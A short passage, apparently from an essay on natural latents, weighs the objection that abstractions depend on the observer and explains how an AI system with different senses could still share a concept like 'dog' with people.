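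A more philosophical objection is that abstractions depend on the observer. Neural networks' concepts may resemble people's because the networks learn from photographs and text that people made, at the scale of human senses and instruments. Even in physics, the entropy of a gas depends on how finely one divides its possible states, and temperature has a different physical basis in a gas of molecules than in radiation. For natural latents, the physical basis matters less than the relation between the parts, but someone must still choose the parts and assign them probabilities. The theorem therefore supports agreement between observers who share these choices, but does not establish that every possible observer would make them.

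AI systems might also learn from variables that give people very little information. When a reader raised this in response to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, the reply was that the two models may have learned from different sources, as long as they agree about the parts of the world in question. A system with an infrared camera could therefore share the concept "dog" with a person, provided that they make the same predictions about how dogs look and sound, and that the system's latents mediate between the dogs' appearance and sound.
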